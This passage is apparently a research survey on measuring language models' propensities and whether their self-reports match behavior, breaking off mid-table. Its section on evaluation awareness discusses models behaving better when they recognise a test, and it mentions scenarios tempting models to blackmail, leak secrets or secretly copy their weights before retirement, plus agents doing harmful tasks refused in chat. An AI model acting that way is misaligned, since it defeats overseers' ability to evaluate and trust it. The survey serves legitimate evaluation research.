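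Many researchers call a disposition a "propensity". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) counts biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits as propensities. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish what a system tends to do (its propensities) from what it can do (its capabilities). Researchers testing a capability such as arithmetic can check the model's answers against an answer key. For a propensity, they have to use their own measurement as the key, so if the measurement is wrong, an accurate self-report will look inaccurate.

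Researchers have to measure instilled dispositions too, as Plunkett and colleagues did, because training does not always produce the intended result. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned an open model toward preset attitudes to financial risk and then checked its choices, which matched the targets closely. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, instilled preferences through instructions in the prompt and also used the model's measured choices under those instructions as the standard, rather than the text of the instructions.

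### Counting how often a model does something

The most direct method is to put a model in the same kind of situation many times and count how often it behaves a certain way. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations, the model answers exam questions in subjects such as law or biology, and a simulated user then insists that a different answer is right. The researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. Each subject is one "condition" with its own rate based on 20 questions.

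Language models often give the same answer each time they are asked a question, even though they choose their words partly at random. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas and sampled 20 responses to each. On average, more than 90% of a model's responses recommended the same action, even on dilemmas that divided people evenly. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 samples. Asking one question 200 times therefore reveals little about a disposition beyond how the model answers that question, so researchers usually learn more from asking 200 different questions.

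### The noise ceiling

Suppose a model's true rate of giving in on questions about law is 50%. With 20 questions, it might easily give in 8 or 12 times instead of 10, for a measured rate of 40% or 60%. Even if the model reported its true rates exactly, its reports would not match the measured rates.

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given this sampling error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true rates across conditions, and let e be the typical sampling error of a measured rate. The errors are unrelated to the true rates, so the variance of the measured rates is σ² + e². A perfect predictor reports the true rates, and its correlation with the measured ones is:

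ceiling = σ / √(σ² + e²)

For a true rate p and n independent samples, the sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose that the true rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that roughly two thirds of the conditions lie between 40% and 60%. The ceiling then depends on the number of samples:

| Samples per condition | Typical sampling error | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 points | .67 |
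| 50 | 6.9 points | .82 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | .94 |

With 20 samples, the sampling error is larger than the differences the researchers want to detect, which limits how strongly a model's self-reports can correlate with its measured behavior. A correlation of .30 would then be about 45% of the highest correlation possible. With 200 samples, that maximum is higher, so the same .30 would be only about 32% of it.

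Researchers do not know the true spread, so they must estimate the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar simulate pairs of repeat measurements from the measured rates and correlate the two members of each pair. This correlation is called the reliability. The ceiling is its square root, because both repeat measurements contain noise but a perfect predictor's answers contain none. Noise has already spread the measured rates apart, so simulating from them may overestimate the ceiling somewhat.

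Blandfort and Pawar discard any combination of model and evaluation whose reliability is below .5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about .71. In the example above, 20 samples per condition would fail this test and 24 would just pass. Without such a rule, a low correlation could mean either that the model's self-reports are inaccurate or that the measurement was too noisy to tell.

A difference between two rates is even noisier, because each rate adds its own error. In their demographic-bias evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar compared how often a model decided in favor of each of two groups, with 50 samples per group. When both rates are near 50%, the sampling error of the difference is about 10 points, roughly as large as the variation they were trying to measure. They had to drop five of the twelve model versions from that evaluation.

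### When a model always does the same thing

Some behavior varies too little for a correlation to be informative. In one evaluation, models face 24 scenarios that tempt them to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Five of Blandfort and Pawar's twelve model versions, including every version of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, never did any of these in 20 attempts at each scenario. Four more combinations of model and evaluation had a rate of zero in every condition.

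If a model reports that it would never blackmail anyone, and it never does so in the test, its report matches the measured behavior. The correlation is still undefined, because the behavior doesn't vary across conditions. The researchers reasonably exclude such cases, but their correlations then describe only models that misbehave at least sometimes. Recognizing a correct "never" requires comparing the reported and measured levels directly.

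A measured rate of zero also does not prove that the true rate is zero. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time in a scenario has about a 12% chance of not misbehaving in any of 20 attempts. Pooling all 480 attempts rules out an average rate much above 0.6%, but a widely used model could still misbehave often at that rate.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers often measure a bias with paired prompts that differ in a single feature, as Gao and colleagues did with applicants' names. A consistent difference in the answers must then come from that feature. Testing whether the difference exceeds chance takes many pairs.

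Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used this method to test whether models favor the companies that made them. In one experiment, a user asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop and mentions a possible investment in an AI company. The choice of company should not affect the answer, but Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI.

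GPT models showed no such bias toward their developer. Betley and colleagues point out that a null result like this could mean either that a model favors its developer but keeps that preference out of its answer, or that it has no such preference. They also do not assume that a model that favors its developer in one test will do so everywhere.

Paired prompts work only if researchers can change the feature without changing the correct answer. If a prompt just asks whether to invest in Anthropic, replacing "Anthropic" with "OpenAI" could change the correct answer, since one company might be the better investment. Betley and colleagues suspect that models' values influence such answers too, but this method cannot measure that influence. Even a small change can carry unintended information. A name chosen to indicate race may also suggest an applicant's age or social class, and a model might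 be responding to that.

### Forcing a choice in both orders

Researchers can also make a model choose between two options. Buchanan and Foster, for example, asked models to choose between an investment with an expected return of 5% and one with a higher return but more risk. A series of such choices shows how much return a model will give up for safety. When the options differ in several attributes, researchers can use logistic regression to estimate how much weight the model gives each one.

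The drawback is that models often respond to an option's position or letter. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an example from a model called Laya. When "poor people" was option A and "rich people" was option B, Laya chose A with a probability of .83. When the two were swapped, it chose A with a probability of .84. A researcher who tested only one order would have found a strong preference for whichever group was listed first. Averaged over both orders, Laya has almost no preference between the groups.

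The bias is hard to correct without reordering the options. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5-mini favored the option listed first when it restated its answer in its own words, but the one listed last when it answered yes or no. A correction designed for one type of question could therefore increase the bias on another. *GYROval* (2026) reports that neither telling models the order is random nor letting them reason first removes the bias. It concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when researchers can see only a model's text.

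Babu and colleagues screened their questions by checking whether models' choices depended on the order of the options. They put 200 candidate questions to six models and kept a question only if at least five of the models favored the same option in both orders, which eliminated 90 questions. They also screened models, and rejected Llama-3.1-8B because its choice changed with the order 78% of the time. After this screening, a model's choices were very repeatable. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, two fresh runs of the same model scored .979, compared with about .89 for unrelated models.

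However, Buchanan and Foster found that order mattered mainly when a model was close to indifferent, so a strict screen probably removes the weak preferences. A model might describe its strong preferences well but its weak ones badly, and a screened test would not detect this.

An overall rate can also look stable while individual answers change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social groups that included an "unknown" option. Using one fixed order of the answer options instead of all three misstated the share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer depending only on the order. These switches hardly matter for the overall rate, but self-report tests usually compare rates across conditions, and a few changed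 answers can change how the conditions rank when each has only 20 questions.

### Turning questionnaires into scenarios

Psychologists have long measured people's dispositions by asking whether they agree with statements such as "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes". A model's agreement with such a statement is itself a self-report, so researchers need to observe the model's behavior separately to check whether the report is accurate. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore turned such statements into situations.

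They first rewrote each statement as a tendency in giving advice. For example, the statement about being upset became a recommendation to look at things from the other person's side. A language model then wrote realistic requests for advice with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked work commitments or savings. The two actions are booking at once, which counts as impulsive, and waiting. The tested model replies in its own words, and another model classifies which action it recommended.

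Three people checked whether each scenario tested its statement, and the researchers kept only those that all three approved, which excluded 8%. To see whether the checkers would catch mismatches, the researchers shuffled the statements among 100 scenarios, and the rejection rate rose to 87%.

Scenarios without this kind of check are less trustworthy. Romero and colleagues had GPT-4o write more than 8,000 multiple-choice scenarios for 28 propensities, each meant to separate two neighboring levels on a seven-point scale. A newer model, GPT-5.1, judged which levels each scenario would suit without seeing the intended answer. Its judgment matched the intended answer exactly for 30.5% of the scenarios and came within one level for 83.2%. Such scenarios may be good enough to tell a cautious model from a reckless one, but probably not to make finer distinctions.

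Taubenfeld and colleagues also told the models to commit to one action, since otherwise they tended to hedge. The resulting rates describe what a model recommends when a user insists on a clear answer. A model that usually says "it depends" without that instruction could score as equally impulsive as one that always confidently recommends booking the trip.

### Having people or other models rate the behavior

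Researchers can use ratings to measure traits that are hard to count, such as caution or originality. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models to everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the responses for five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

People often disagree about how cautious a response is, which is another source of noise. The reliability of the human ratings, once averaged for each model, was between .31 and .62 depending on the trait. This limited the correlation any self-report could reach to between .55 and .78. The human and model ratings correlated at .51 on average, so they measured something in common, but far from the same thing.

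Model raters are inexpensive and consistent, but they can make the same error every time. For example, their ratings of verbosity correlated with the number of words at .87, compared with .44 for the human ratings. People seem to have judged whether a response was longer than necessary, while the models mostly rated its length. Averaging several model raters would not fix an error they share. Their ratings and the tested model's self-reports may also be biased toward the same picture of a good assistant, which would make the self-reports look more accurate than they are.

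Ratings are more reliable when the rater has a narrow question to answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues' model rater only had to match each reply to one of two actions, and it agreed with the researchers on all 100 replies they checked. Some evaluations don't need a rater. In another of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, the model plays an airline agent whose customer keeps demanding something that company policy forbids, and a program records whether the model makes a forbidden change to the reservation database.

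### The result depends on how researchers ask

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. Most comparisons of models' stated and revealed preferences force the model to choose between two options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects the result.

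The researchers studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking each model which of two values should take priority, for every pair of values and in five wordings. They measured revealed preferences by giving each model 3,000 moral dilemmas with two possible actions, each supported by certain values. A value "won" when the model chose an action it supported and "lost" when the model rejected one. The researchers turned these wins and losses into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess, then calculated the correlation between the stated and revealed rankings.

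When the models had to choose a side both in stating their values and in the dilemmas, the correlation between Llama-3.1-405B's stated values and its choices was about .2. The researchers then let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" when stating their values, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about .7, although its choices in the dilemmas had not changed. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they declined so often that few choices remained to rank.

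Taken alone, the first result could suggest that Llama hardly knows its own priorities, while the second could suggest that it knows them well. The second method is reasonable because forcing a model to rank two values it treats as equal adds noise, but it also restricts the test to comparisons in which the model chose one value over the other. The third result suggests that many models have no complete ranking of values to report. For those models, "it depends" may be the accurate answer, and a method that discards that answer cannot count it as accurate.

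Even among self-reports, results depend on the question format. Contreras asked the 25 models about the same tendencies in two ways, with statements to rate and with short multiple-choice scenarios. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067. Results also depend on wording. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that if a model predicts different behavior for two descriptions of the same situation, at least one of the predictions must be wrong.

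### Models that notice the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but it may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use even when it doesn't mention this (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*).

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for internal signs of evaluation awareness in six open models. They computed a direction from the difference between each model's activations on prompts beginning "You are talking to a real user" and on prompts beginning "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along it. When a real conversation was paired with a question from an honesty test, the score at each model's best layer correctly identified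 the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written responses to the honesty test showed no sign of awareness. Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested will therefore miss a good deal. However, part of the score may reflect style, since ordinary conversations do not read like test questions.

Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which making models more or less aware of being tested changed their behavior, though not always in the same direction, and another in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise finds only a weak link between detecting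 tests and behaving differently in them, although it examined the behavior of just one model in depth.

A model might behave well in tests because it recognizes them, and behave worse elsewhere. Researchers who check its self-reports against those tests would then mark a false "I would never do that" as accurate and an honest "I sometimes would" as an error. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their method cannot detect this problem, and that some of the zero rates among the strongest models might come from recognizing the test.

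A test can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by cues that only tests have, such as an implausible company name or an unusually tidy set of files. A model given an unusually dangerous task may suspect a test, but it would presumably suspect one if the same task came up in real use, so its behavior in the test is still a fair guide. Suspicion caused by test-only cues is a problem because those cues would be absent in real use.

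### Which situations does the report describe?

A disposition exists only relative to a set of situations, so even a perfect measurement depends on which situations researchers choose. For example, a model might give in to 5% of objections about arithmetic and 60% of objections about law. If 80% of the test questions concern arithmetic and the rest concern law, its overall rate is 16%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 49%. Both figures are correct, so a model that reports "about 15%" is either accurate or badly wrong depending on a mixture of questions it may never have seen.

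A mismatch between a report and a measurement may mean only that they concern different situations. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that reports that it recommends considering other people's perspectives, but then advises against doing so in a case where the other person's view is plainly harmful. Its general description isn't false because of that one case. To reduce this problem, they compared self-reports only with behavior in scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed on what to do, since a model's choice is more likely to reflect its own tendency when no answer is obviously right.

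Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think the gap is especially wide between models that answer questions and models that act as agents, with access to tools, files and email. In their example of a written scenario, the model learns that its weights will be retired tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and that it must now decide whether to do so. A working agent in the same situation would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email about tomorrow's software update, and would have to work out for itself that the update concerned it and that it could copy itself. They also cite evidence that models acting as agents often carry out harmful requests that they would refuse in a chat. A model could therefore predict its chat behavior correctly and still be wrong about what it does as an agent.

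Researchers can narrow the gap by describing the situations more fully when they ask. In some versions of their test, Blandfort and Pawar show the model the exact questions they used to measure its behavior. This makes clear what the report is about, but the task becomes closer to predicting answers to particular prompts than to describing a general tendency. Someone who wants to know how a model behaves in untested situations cannot give it the questions in advance.

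## How well do models' descriptions of themselves match their native behavior?

In Plunkett and colleagues' third experiment, GPT-4o's reports of its native weights correlated with the measured weights at .46 before any training in self-report. That is a moderately good match, but the model only had to put numbers on five attributes of a cereal or a vacuum system. Other researchers have asked models about broader tendencies, such as caution, empathy and honesty, without training them to answer, and mostly found a much weaker match. The exceptions depend on what they asked and when.

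### Models rate themselves low on impulsiveness

Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed with the 155 questionnaire statements behind the advice scenarios. The statements concern empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' advice. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of 4 for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

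This contrast is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because a rating of 3 out of 7 does not correspond to a particular percentage. The comparison also covered only dilemmas on which people had disagreed, so a model that recommends the impulsive action in 55% of them might still be careful in ordinary situations.

Comparing models with one another avoids this problem. If self-ratings are informative, models that rate themselves as more impulsive should give more impulsive advice, whatever the numbers on the scale mean. But the ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked on a trait.

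Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested whether each model, taken separately, acted more often on the statements it agreed with most. This avoids the problem that models may use the scale differently, so that one model's 3 means the same as another's 5. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative. The researchers interpret the negative results as a sign that the ratings predict very little, not as evidence that models reliably do the opposite of what they report.

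*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) also compared questionnaire answers with behavior and found an average difference of 22.7 percentage points. In a fifth of the comparisons, the difference was at least 40 points. The largest gap was again in impulsiveness, specifically the kind driven by strong emotion, but this time models often reported more of it than they showed. The two studies used different statements and situations, so they do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that we can't correct self-reports with a simple rule, such as assuming that a model is always more impulsive than it says.

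Models' reports of how they behave as agents are also unreliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 aspects of their behavior on everyday tasks, such as what they do when they cannot satisfy all of a user's constraints. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options reordered each time. The answers only partly matched what the models did, and did not reliably identify even the models' most common behavior.

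### A questionnaire written for language models

Most questionnaires of this kind come from human psychology, and a model might describe itself badly on them simply because human traits do not capture how models differ. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 questions about habits typical of language models, such as flattering the user, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

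The answers formed five groups, and answers within each group tended to rise and fall together. Contreras named the groups responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution, including refusing ambiguous requests), boldness (original and opinionated answers) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help). The models described themselves consistently across runs, with correlations of at least .965.

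Consistent answers can still be wrong, so Contreras compared them with the human and model ratings of 2,500 everyday responses. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
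| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| **Average** | **.09** | **.13** | **.51** |

People and model raters agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' own descriptions had almost no relation to what people saw (average .09, 95% interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the human ratings cannot explain a result this low.

The mismatch between models' self-descriptions and human ratings is clearest for guardedness, because people rated that trait most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Contreras suggests that post-training may teach models to call themselves careful regardless of how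 cautious they are, although Claude's description of itself as less guarded does not easily fit this explanation.

Verbosity may be an exception. The correlation of .40 is about 71% of the maximum the noise allows, but its 95% interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a response (.12). The questions were mainly about how often models add unrequested extras, so the models may have known something about that without knowing how long their answers are.

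For responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at .53 with model raters' scores but at only .18 with people's, although both groups rated the same models. A researcher who had used only model raters would have concluded that models describe their responsiveness fairly well. The gap could arise because the models describing themselves and the models rating them share an idea of what a good assistant is like. The difference is only just statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated.

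Contreras's results rule out human vocabulary as the main cause of the mismatch, but the questions may still have been too general. A model's description of itself as cautious may refer to situations quite unlike the 20 prompts used to measure its behavior.

### Specific questions work better, but mostly within one conversation

People's answers to broad questions about themselves also predict their behavior poorly. The most widely used personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scores on these traits rarely correlate above .20 with particular behaviors. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing correlate much more strongly with whether they do it, at about .47.

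Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether the same is true of 11 language models. They asked the models both broad questions, such as whether they saw themselves as cautious, and specific ones, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. The models then played the card game, which measures risk-taking, and did three other tasks. These measured sycophancy (going along with others' opinions), honesty (how well a model calibrates its confidence) and implicit bias (sorting things in line with stereotypes).

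The researchers ran each model under 54 conditions. They varied the randomness of its answers, its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) and whether the questions concerned one policy or its opposite, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They calculated the correlation between report and behavior across these conditions. This correlation shows whether a model's behavior changes along with its report, but not whether the report accurately describes its usual behavior.

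In half of the tests, the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. In the other half, it did the task in a new conversation, with no record of its answers. The correlations for the specific questions were:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

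Within one conversation, the correlation averaged .40 across the first three tasks, close to the human figure. Even then, answers to the Big Five questions barely predicted behavior on these tasks, with correlations of at most .07. So part of the mismatch in other studies may come from overly broad questions.

The results for separate conversations matter more to an overseer, who wants to know what a model will do when it has not just described its intentions. In that setting, the models' self-reports no longer predicted their sycophancy. Their self-reports about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two settings (a correlation of .59), but their behavior was not (−.02). This suggests that answering the questions changed the behavior. If a model has just written that it intends to stick to its own judgment, it can see that sentence when others disagree with it later in the same conversation,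 and may act accordingly.

For honesty, however, most of the correlation remained after the separation. The models' behavior in this task was also more stable across conversations (.45). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-reports can predict behavior across conversations only when something other than the immediate prompt, such as training, determines the behavior.

Implicit bias was the most stable behavior (.98), but the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more its answers followed stereotypes. The researchers had expected this negative correlation between reports and behavior, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. They left this task out of the average of .40, and including it lowers the average to .25.

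Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across all four tasks in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. So specific questions help, but they are not enough to make models' self-descriptions match their behavior. Taubenfeld and colleagues had also matched their statements closely to their scenarios, and the ratings still predicted little of the models' behavior.

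Kocielnik and colleagues then assigned the models 30 fictional characters to give them a more definite identity. This made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of cases, but it did not restore the link between self-reports and behavior in any model, and reduced the correlation for honesty from .53 to .38. *The Personality Illusion* had similarly found that assigned characters changed models' descriptions of themselves much more reliably than how they behaved.

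### Stated preferences predict advice better than performance

Britain's AI Security Institute obtained much higher correlations by asking about preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models every possible pair from a list of 72 potential donation recipients and asked which of the two they preferred. The rankings derived from these answers correlated at .91 to .92 with the models' direct rankings of 36 of the recipients.

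In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked which of two recipients to donate to. Rankings based on the models' advice correlated with their stated preferences at .94 to .98. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were .80 to .91.

These figures show that stated preferences can be stable and can predict what a model does in a new conversation. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions, so a model could score highly here by giving the same opinion twice, without knowing anything about its own habits. The advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

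The models' refusals are better evidence, because the models were never told to base them on preferences. All five models more often declined to give advice involving recipients they liked less, with correlations of .57 to .83. A model's stated preferences therefore predicted its refusals, which a user would notice but might not expect.

The link nearly disappeared when the models had a task. They answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, and the prompt said correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The model with the strongest effect got 88.9% right for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect in harder tasks that required tools, but with only ten recipients per model, they could have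 missed a small one. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh such preferences.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also found stable preferences that were weakly linked to other behavior, in seven other models. The models' preference rankings correctly predicted 94% of their new choices between outcomes. Agreement between two sets of choices is therefore weak evidence that a model would act on its preferences elsewhere.

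### Can another model follow the description?

All these studies limited models to ratings or fixed choices, which may not capture all of a model's self-knowledge. Babu and colleagues let models describe themselves in their own words, then tested whether another model could use the description to make the same choices. They named their test after the "quine", a computer program that prints its own source code.

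Researchers had ten models from nine developers describe their values, preferences, personality and how they make decisions, then gave each description to other models as a system prompt. These reader models then answered 110 forced-choice questions, such as whether a headline should have "a memorable rounded figure" or the exact, awkward one. If a description captured its writer's preferences and the reader could act on it, the reader's choices should have moved toward the writer's.

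To measure this, the researchers asked each question several times and recorded how often each model chose the first option. Call this share p for the writer and q for the reader. The difference between the two models on that question is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D:

D = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

H measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is 0 if a model always picks the same option and 1 if it picks each option half the time. D is the unpredictability added by mixing the two models' answers. It is 0 if both models always give the same answer and 1 if they always give opposite answers, which makes the mixture as unpredictable as a coin toss.

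The fidelity score is 1 minus the average D over all the questions, so 1 means that the two models' choices are identical. For a question on which the writer always chooses the first option, the reader's score would be:

| How often the reader chooses the first option | Fidelity on that question |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 75% | .86 |
| 50% | .69 |
| 0% | 0 |

Models can disagree a good deal and still have a high fidelity score, because fidelity is not the percentage of matching answers. Different models scored .892 on average without any description, and a retested model scored .979, so a perfect description could have raised the score by only about .09.

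The descriptions did not raise the average score. After reading a 500-word description, the average reader scored .875, slightly lower than before. Descriptions of 100 and 2,000 words did no better. Telling the writers that another model would use the text made no difference, nor did telling the reader to answer exactly as the entity described would. For every kind of self-description tested as a system prompt, the data rule out an average gain of .01 or more for these models and questions.

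Reading a description changed the readers' probability of choosing an option by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 9 after reading unrelated prose of the same length. But most of the change was not toward the writer's choices, and in 15 of 20 pairs the reader ended up farther from them. The descriptions did worst on questions about the model itself. Even a fresh copy of the writer matched its usual choices less closely after reading its own description, falling from .979 to .918.

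A possible explanation is that a system prompt is too weak to change a model's preferences. To test this, Babu and colleagues gave readers an "answer key" listing the writer's choices on the same 110 questions. This raised fidelity from .863 to .960 in the first group of three models, and two other groups also showed clear gains. A prompt can therefore change a model's choices almost completely. Still, copying listed answers is easier than inferring them from a general description.

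### Descriptions of assigned preferences

The researchers therefore also tested descriptions of preferences they had assigned. They wrote three policies of about 150 words each. One called for caution and human oversight, one for autonomy and discovery, and one for judging everything by its effect on total welfare. They gave three models one policy at a time as a system prompt and measured each model's choices under it. With the policy still in the prompt, each model then wrote a description of itself for the other two models to read.

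These are the average gains in fidelity, all measured on the same 57 questions:

| Text given to the reader | Gain |
|---|---|
| The policy itself | +.198 |
| Self-description written under the policy | +.185 |
| Ordinary self-description | −.010 |

Models can therefore follow a general description of someone's preferences, and they can write one that works almost as well as the original policy. The writer had the assigned policy in its prompt, so it could produce a good description by rephrasing that text. It had no such text for its native preferences, so the experiment does not show that models know their assigned preferences but not their native ones. Plunkett and colleagues' models had a harder task, since their training examples never stated the weights they had to report.

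A description also had much less room to improve the match for native preferences than for assigned policies. The same readers started at a fidelity of about .86 for native preferences and about .68 for assigned policies, under which the writer's choices were unusual.

Native preferences may also be harder to summarize. The assigned ones came from 150 words, so a short description could capture them. A model's native choices about headlines, foreign aid and AI governance may not follow from any principles that would fit on a page. Some other results support this. When readers saw 50 to 57 of the writer's choices on other questions, their average gain was −.008, with an interval from −.041 to .024. The researchers also gave a list of one model's choices to that model and to another, and asked both to describe the preferences behind them. Neither description worked clearly better than the other,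 and both worked worse than the one the first model had written without the list.

If real examples and outside observers can't convey a model's preferences either, a failed self-description does not prove that the model lacks self-knowledge. Babu and colleagues point out that a description can fail this test and still be accurate. For example, "I value honesty" may be true of the writer, but it won't help a reader who values honesty just as much choose between two headlines.

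A better comparison would fine-tune a model on choices alone, so that the policy it learns never appears in its prompt, and then ask the model to describe itself. If the description no longer helped readers, the gain of .185 probably came from the model having the policy text to rephrase. If it still helped, the difference would more likely come from the native preferences themselves, or from how little room they left for improvement.

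## Do models report the biases that sway their decisions?

A model can make many kinds of mistakes when it describes its whole personality. Whether an applicant's religion affects its loan decisions is a narrower question, and researchers can measure the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before deciding, so they have a chance to mention religion if it affected the decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines an "unverbalized bias" as a factor that has a causal effect on a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites as a reason. A causal effect here means that changing the factor systematically shifts the decisions in one direction. "Bias" covers any systematic preference, fair or unfair.

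Written reasoning explains one decision, so it is not a self-report about a disposition. But a model that hardly ever mentions religion across thousands of loan decisions gives readers the impression that religion rarely affects those decisions, which may be false.

### How to find biases that nobody suspected

Researchers usually pick a bias in advance, such as race or gender, and build a test for it. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for biases. For loans, they sorted the applications into ten groups by similarity and showed three from each group to o3, an OpenAI model. It proposed 256 factors, some of them duplicates, that might sway a biased evaluator. It saw only the applications, not the tested models' decisions.

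Another model then wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checked whether the versions differed in anything else that could affect the decision. Across all tasks, this check removed 42% of the factors. For example, the "longer" résumés also listed more accomplishments, and the résumés with a less prestigious college often listed a lower degree too.

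Next, the researchers dropped any factor that the tested model cited as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications. Later they applied the same limit to the pairs in which the two versions led to different decisions, since only those pairs are evidence of an effect. They tested the remaining factors on more and more pairs, and stopped testing a factor early if its result was clear or it had almost no chance of reaching significance.

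To test the method, researchers wrote biases into the instructions of Gemma 3 27B. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases that they had told the model to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that they had told it to state.

### Counting the decisions that flip

The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which the model made the same decision twice. Suppose they test 2,500 pairs of applications that differ in one sentence about religion. In 120 pairs, the model approves only the version with a minority religion, and in 70 it approves only the other version. The effect is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

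(120 − 70) / 2,500 = 2 percentage points

If religion had no effect, the 190 flips should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

(120 − 70)² / (120 + 70) = 50² / 190 ≈ 13.2

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.03% of the time. This probability is called the p-value.

A researcher who tests many factors will find some that pass by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual 5% limit by the number of factors tested (the Bonferroni correction). The example passes with 84 factors, where the limit is about 0.06%, but narrowly fails with 190, where it is about 0.026%. The correction will therefore miss some real but small biases.

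### What seven models left out

The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. This table shows how many of the seven had each kind of unverbalized bias:

| Task | Inputs | Favoring women | Favoring racial, ethnic or religious minorities | Other |
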